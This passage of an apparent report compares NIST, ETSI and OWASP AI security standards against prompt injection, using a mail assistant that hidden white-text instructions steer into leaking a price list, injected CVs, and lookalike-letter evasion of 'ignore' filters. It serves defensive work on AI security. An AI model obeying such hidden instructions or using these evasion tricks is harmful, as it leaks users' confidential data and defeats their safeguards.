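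The other scenario, software that screens CVs, is closer to the mail assistant. A conventional classifier can't follow a hidden instruction to approve an application, but an applicant could still choose words that raise the score. If the company replaced the classifier with an LLM, the hidden instruction could also work.

The outline names SI-10 (input validation) and SI-15 (output filtering) as candidates but doesn't adjust them yet. It also lists SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A factory can easily do that with its sensors, but a mail assistant that accepted only trusted sources would ignore most mail from outside the company, which is much of what the employee wants summarised.

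### The state of the LLM overlay

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, lists five planned use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, as an assistant or LLM
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The mail assistant falls under both the first and third overlays because it writes text and takes actions. NIST allows organisations to combine overlays, but it plans to publish the volume on agents last. A company that waited for the full set would therefore have to wait longest for advice on the assistant's riskiest feature, its ability to act.

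On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name didn't change the plans or the earlier documents.

The page updated that day lists no draft of the LLM overlay. NIST had also planned to issue drafts of the general and predictive AI volumes by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, but in October the page still had only the January outline. NIST intended to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. For now, a company with a mail assistant can use the three-step method, but it has to choose and adjust the controls itself.

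### ETSI writes a new baseline

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), whose number is EN 304 223, doesn't require an organisation to have another catalogue in place. ETSI adopted it as a European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards had to follow by 30 September 2026, and any that conflicted with it had to be gone by the same date. The standard treats AI security as part of cybersecurity, so it combines familiar duties, such as keeping an inventory and publishing a way to report vulnerabilities, with duties specific to AI. It sorts 13 principles into five phases of a system's life:

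| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected |
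| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Under each principle, ETSI lists provisions and says who is mainly responsible for them. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The company that builds the mail assistant and runs it for its own staff is both a "developer" and a "system operator", so it has both sets of duties.

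The term "prompt injection" appears only in the introduction, which lists the indirect form among the differences between AI and traditional software. The definitions cover "prompt" and "system prompt" but not the attack. The provision on threat modelling names data poisoning and two attacks that extract information about training data. A company that treated that list as complete could overlook prompt injection, the main threat to its mail assistant.

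The requirements cover prompt injection under the more general name "adversarial attack", which ETSI defines as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. The email with the white text fits this definition. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand such attacks. No known design lets a model read arbitrary email and withstand every injection, so an assessor could fail any mail assistant or pass it after a few tests, depending on how strict they are.

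Provision 5.1.2-6 is more useful. It limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function, and requires the company to assess the risk of granting them. A developer can apply this by disconnecting the mail tool while the system writes summaries, and a tester can check the result by replacing the mail tool with a stub.

Another provision, 5.2.5-4.1, recommends evaluating outputs to make sure that they don't give operators or end-users unintended influence over the system. The sender of the white text is neither an operator nor an end-user, because ETSI's end-users are employees and consumers who use the system, and a stranger who sends an email does not use it. The recommendation therefore fits direct injection by an employee better than the indirect attack that ETSI mentions in its introduction.

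### An admission of remaining risk

Provision 5.1.3-4 recommends continuous monitoring and adds that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after an organisation has applied its controls. Such an admission is unusual in a baseline standard, and it agrees with David C's advice to treat prompt injection as a residual risk. ETSI doesn't specify how much higher the risk is or what it is being compared with, though conventional software is the natural comparison.

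Under the standard, a developer that can't resolve a threat must inform the operator, and the operator must inform the end-users. For the mail assistant, this could mean a notice that hidden text in an email may change what the assistant does, with advice to check the recipient before approving a message. Developers must also have plans for security risks that they can't remove with an update. The standard doesn't define how much remaining risk is acceptable, so the company has to set that limit itself.

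ETSI similarly requires a company that counts human oversight as a control to design, verify and maintain technical measures that ensure the oversight reduces risk. An "Approve" button wouldn't be enough if nobody checked, for instance with test prompts, whether employees refuse dangerous requests.

ETSI's provisions on updates also suit models that change. ETSI requires developers and operators to repeat evaluations of released models they intend to use, and recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs new security tests. It also recommends that developers give operators preview access or versioned interfaces. The company could write this into its contract with the model provider.

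### Checking conformity with ETSI's standard

ETSI describes a companion document, TS 104 216, as guidance on how to evaluate and validate AI systems against the provisions of EN 304 223. ETSI lists it as an informative reference, so a company can conform to EN 304 223 without using it.

An assessor can check some provisions in minutes by confirming that something exists. For example, developers must publish hashes for model components that they pass on to others, and must have a clear and accessible policy for reporting vulnerabilities. It is harder to determine whether the system withstands adversarial attacks, because the relevant provision doesn't set the terms of a red-team test. Two assessors could therefore test the same mail assistant and reach opposite conclusions.

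A buyer would learn a good deal about the supplier's documents and procedures from a certificate that reads only "conforms to EN 304 223", but little about the product's resistance to prompt injection. The buyer should also ask for the test method and the measured rates.

### OWASP keeps the form and changes the content

OWASP's AISVS is the most detailed of the three. Version 1.0, published in 2026, contains 191 requirements in 12 chapters, from training data to monitoring. Two chapters cover agents and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. As in ASVS, each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, Level 2 for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. The mail assistant reads confidential correspondence, so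 it should meet at least Level 2.

AISVS doesn't repeat general application security requirements. In a draft of the preface, OWASP leaves matters such as session management and SQL injection to ASVS and tells organisations to apply the two standards together. It leaves governance to documents such as ISO/IEC 42001. This keeps AISVS short, but testers can miss flaws that involve both web and AI security. In the Discourse flaw, for example, the missing output encoding was a web problem and the source of the script was an AI problem, so the testers for each standard might expect the other testers to find it.

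OWASP also takes the broad view of security. The same preface allows requirements that reduce a security, privacy or safety risk, and Chapter 7's title combines output control with "safety assurance". NIST's overlays, by contrast, are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. A jailbreak that produces malicious software but leaks nothing could therefore fall within AISVS but outside a NIST overlay.

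The published drafts show how OWASP approached inputs and agents, but their wording isn't final. In June, a talk listing from OWASP (2026) still described more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters, so the team must have dropped or merged more than half of them to reach 191.

For inputs, the blog post *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends four of the draft requirements as a Level 1 starting point: screening for prompt injection, a hierarchy of instructions, explicit schemas for inputs, and treating text extracted from images or audio as untrusted. A tester can confirm that the mail assistant has the first two, but can only measure how often they work. Schemas work for an order number but not for the body of an email. The fourth requirement matters because an attacker who can't get text past the filter may put it in an image instead.

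Another draft requirement calls for Unicode normalisation, which replaces variants of a character with one standard form, before the software splits text into tokens. According to the post, this stops attackers from evading filters with lookalike letters and invisible characters. Ordinary normalisation does only part of that. It turns the wide "ｉ" used in some Asian typefaces into a normal "i", but it doesn't change a Cyrillic "о", which looks the same as the Latin letter. To catch "ignоre" spelt with a Cyrillic letter, the developer also needs a table of lookalikes. A tester who tried only wide letters wouldn't discover that the Cyrillic version gets past the filter.

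### Requirements for agents

The agent requirements are easier to verify because ordinary code enforces them. An April 2026 draft of the chapter, *C09 Orchestration and Agentic Action*, begins with limits on what one agent run may consume. The last column below gives a suggested test for the mail assistant.

| Draft requirement | Level | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on recursion, parallel work, time, tokens and money for each run | 1 | Have a stub ask for another document search every time |
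| Running totals for the whole chain of requests, with a hard stop | 2 | Have the stub divide the work among several agents |
| Circuit breakers that end a run when it exceeds its budget | 2 | Check that no tool call goes out after the limit |
| Security tests for runaway loops, exhausted budgets and partial failures | 3 | Repeat one of the developer's tests |
| Budget rules written as code and checked automatically before release | 3 | Submit a change that removes a limit |

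The difference between the first two levels can be expensive. Suppose each run may use 100,000 tokens and start ten further runs, which have the same allowance but cannot start more. A single request can then use 1.1 million tokens without any run exceeding its limit. Level 2 requires the application to count tokens across the whole chain and stop it at one total. These limits protect against runaway costs, which a simple rate limit does not.

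They wouldn't stop the leak of the price list, which takes only one search and one email. The next section of the draft is more relevant because it requires explicit checkpoints before privileged or irreversible actions, which would reasonably include sending a confidential document to an outsider. But the checkpoint still depends on an employee reading the request and noticing that something is wrong.

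OWASP quotes one agent requirement in its final form, C9.4.3: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Any tester can check this, and regular rotation limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. But the requirement doesn't set a maximum interval, so a company that replaced its credentials every ten years would seem to comply. It also has no effect on injection, which doesn't require a stolen credential.

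OWASP supplements the requirements with a 60-page research wiki. For each requirement, the wiki lists the attacks it addresses, steps for verifying it, known gaps and how mature the available tools are. A tester can learn from the wiki that a control is unreliable, but not from the requirement alone. OWASP also warns that the numbering may change between versions, so a contract should include the version when it cites a requirement, as in "v1.0-C9.4.3".

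### The three standards against the five assumptions

The table scores each document by whether it offers something that still works when the assumption fails.

| Assumption | NIST, outline for predictive AI | ETSI, EN 304 223 | OWASP, AISVS 1.0 overview and drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands can be told from data | No: looks for commands as in SQL injection | Partly: systems must withstand crafted inputs, by unspecified means | Partly: screening and an instruction hierarchy |
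| Somebody can specify correct output | Partly: the organisation sets quality metrics | Partly: people assess outputs and operators analyse logs | Partly: a chapter on behaviour and output control |
| A component does only what its code says | Yes: least privilege extends to models and agents | Yes: minimal permissions and monitoring of behaviour | Yes: budgets, hard stops and checkpoints |
| A test result repeats | Partly: new scans after model changes | Partly: new tests after major updates | Partly: a chapter on adversarial robustness |
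| A flaw can be patched | No: no provision for partial repairs | Yes: duties for threats without a fix | Partly: a chapter on monitoring |

Some of these scores are more certain than others. NIST's outline doesn't concern LLMs, so its two failures suggest that the next overlay may have the same problems but don't show that it will. Three of the AISVS scores are based on chapter titles, which are weaker evidence than requirements, so the contents of those chapters could raise or lower them.

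All three standards handle the third assumption best. Least privilege limits what a component can do without requiring anyone to predict what it will do, so the control needs little rewriting. They handle the first assumption worst, because the standards bodies have no equivalent of a parameterised query to recommend. The closest designs, such as CaMeL, restrict what an assistant can do so much that a general standard could hardly require them for every application.

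NIST and ETSI both specify when to repeat tests, but not how many trials to run or how persistent the simulated attacker should be. This omission would be easier to fix than the first, because that would require only agreement on a method, not a new kind of model.

The three methods also place different burdens on a company. Once a NIST overlay exists, a US agency that already follows the moderate baseline could adopt it with little new paperwork. ETSI's standard is only 16 pages long and assigns duties to suppliers as well as customers, so it is well suited to use in contracts. AISVS gives testers the most material, but a company has to work through it in addition to ASVS. The documents don't conflict on any important point, and a company could use ETSI's provisions to decide who is responsible for a control and OWASP's to test it.

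### OWASP's risk list and agent standard

OWASP's 2026 Top 10 for LLM applications still ranks prompt injection first. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, sensitive information disclosure is second and excessive agency is third, up from sixth in 2025. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, and "hidden context exposure" replaced system prompt leakage.

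The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced the list on 2 September and reported over 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours. It also expanded the list's references to CWE, NIST's documents and MITRE ATLAS, which helps companies that already organise their work around one of these. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity said that expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. His firm supports the project and has a stake in the list's contents, but excessive agency's higher ranking is consistent with the attacks on assistants that can send data out.

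In the same announcement, the project introduced the Agent Control Standard, which its developers have donated to OWASP. It is meant to extend OWASP's guidance on agents to enforcement while they run. Steve Wilson, who founded the Top 10, said the aim is to assume that AI will sometimes be fooled and to put enforceable limits on what it can access and do. A reference monitor applies the same principle. The standard was still new to OWASP as of September 2026, and the praise for it in the announcement came from a sponsor, so companies should wait for independent tests before relying on it.

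### Other standards in preparation

NIST is also developing a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework describes goals for a whole organisation, so the profile is more general than an overlay. NIST published a preliminary draft of the profile in December 2025. The NIST outline for predictive AI was a discussion paper for the profile's second workshop in January 2026.

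Two other documents were still drafts in 2025. ISO/IEC 27090 is an international guide to security threats against AI systems, and prEN 18282 is a European standard intended to support Article 15 of the EU AI Act. *From Models to Services* summarises that article as requiring high-risk systems to resist data poisoning, model poisoning, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality.

The European document could have more legal weight than the others. Once the European Commission accepts a standard for this purpose, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that scores job applicants generally would. How that system handles instructions hidden in CVs could decide whether the company has met a legal duty. EN 304 223 refers to the Act only to explain how its roles correspond to the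 Act's providers and deployers.

### Coverage across other frameworks

In November 2026, *From Models to Services* checked seven groups of frameworks and laws against six security goals for models that companies rent. The researchers rated a goal as covered if a framework listed concrete threats or requirements for it, and as partly covered if it was addressed only through general governance or a related category. The table shows their ratings of four frameworks on five of the goals.

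| Goal | OWASP Top 10, 2025 | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the model and application details secret | Covered | Covered | Partly | Partly |
| Keep data confidential | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly |
| Keep the model to its intended behaviour | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly |
| Deliver the agreed model and bill for it correctly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
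| Maintain availability and control costs | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Partly |

The sixth goal is accountability, for example through labels that show where generated content came from. NIST's generative AI profile and the EU AI Act both cover it. The researchers didn't rate NIST's overlays, EN 304 223 or AISVS, and they used the 2025 edition of OWASP's list. They rated whether a document addresses a goal, which is a much easier test to pass than whether its controls work. OWASP's list gets full marks for behaviour because it names prompt injection, though the list can't prevent such attacks.

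For the fourth row, the researchers found no framework that obliges providers to let customers check which model answered them or whether they were billed for the right number of tokens. Suppose the company tests its mail assistant with one model, and a reseller later answers some requests with a cheaper one. The red-team results would no longer apply, and the company may never find out. The researchers cite evidence that some services do deviate from the models they advertise.

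ETSI's requirement to publish hashes doesn't help companies that rent a model detect a substitution, because they never receive the file. They can send the same prompts many times and compare the pattern of replies with what they expect from the agreed model. This statistical test can reveal a substitution but can't identify which model produced any single reply. A standard for rented models could require providers to prove which model they run, although the researchers describe efficient and reliable proof for closed models as an open problem.

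Standards have few proven defences to choose from. In the same review, only 15 of 50 defences had been evaluated on a production service, compared with 45 of 70 studies of attacks and measurements. Of the 20 defences meant to protect a model's behaviour, five had been fully tested against attackers who adapt, seven partially and eight not at all. A standard that required one of those eight would give it more authority than the evidence supports.

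### Does compliance reduce incidents?

Companies adopt standards largely to reduce incidents, but neither NIST's outline nor ETSI's standard gives incident rates for organisations that follow it. McIntosh and colleagues cited several studies that found little empirical evidence that conventional frameworks improve security. The AI standards are also very new. ETSI adopted its baseline in December 2025, and OWASP released AISVS the following year.

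A direct test would compare companies that comply with companies that don't, and it would have to be large. Suppose 4 per cent of companies with LLM applications have a serious incident in a year, and compliance cuts that to 2 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of companies needed in each group is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

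The first bracket contains the standard statistical values for those two percentages. If compliance prevented only a quarter of incidents, the study would need about 5,000 companies in each group.

Even a large study could be misleading. Companies that volunteer for a new standard probably already cared more about security, so they might have fewer incidents without it. Better logging has the opposite effect, because a company that starts recording every tool call will discover leaks it used to miss. Its incident count may rise in the first year even though its security has improved. Researchers could avoid the first problem by introducing the standard first in randomly chosen departments of a large organisation. They could reduce the second by sending the same simulated attacks to every department instead of relying on reports.

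The thousands of incidents behind the OWASP GenAI Security Project's 2026 list show which failures occur often enough to justify a control, but they aren't enough to estimate a control's effect. Researchers would also need to know which of the affected companies had the control in place, and how many companies had it and suffered no incident.

Tests of individual controls give better evidence for now. ELBA's rules remained effective even when the model followed the attacker's instructions, whereas Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks bypassed most filters. A company can use such results to choose among a standard's requirements, starting with those that ordinary code enforces, such as limits on permissions and spending.
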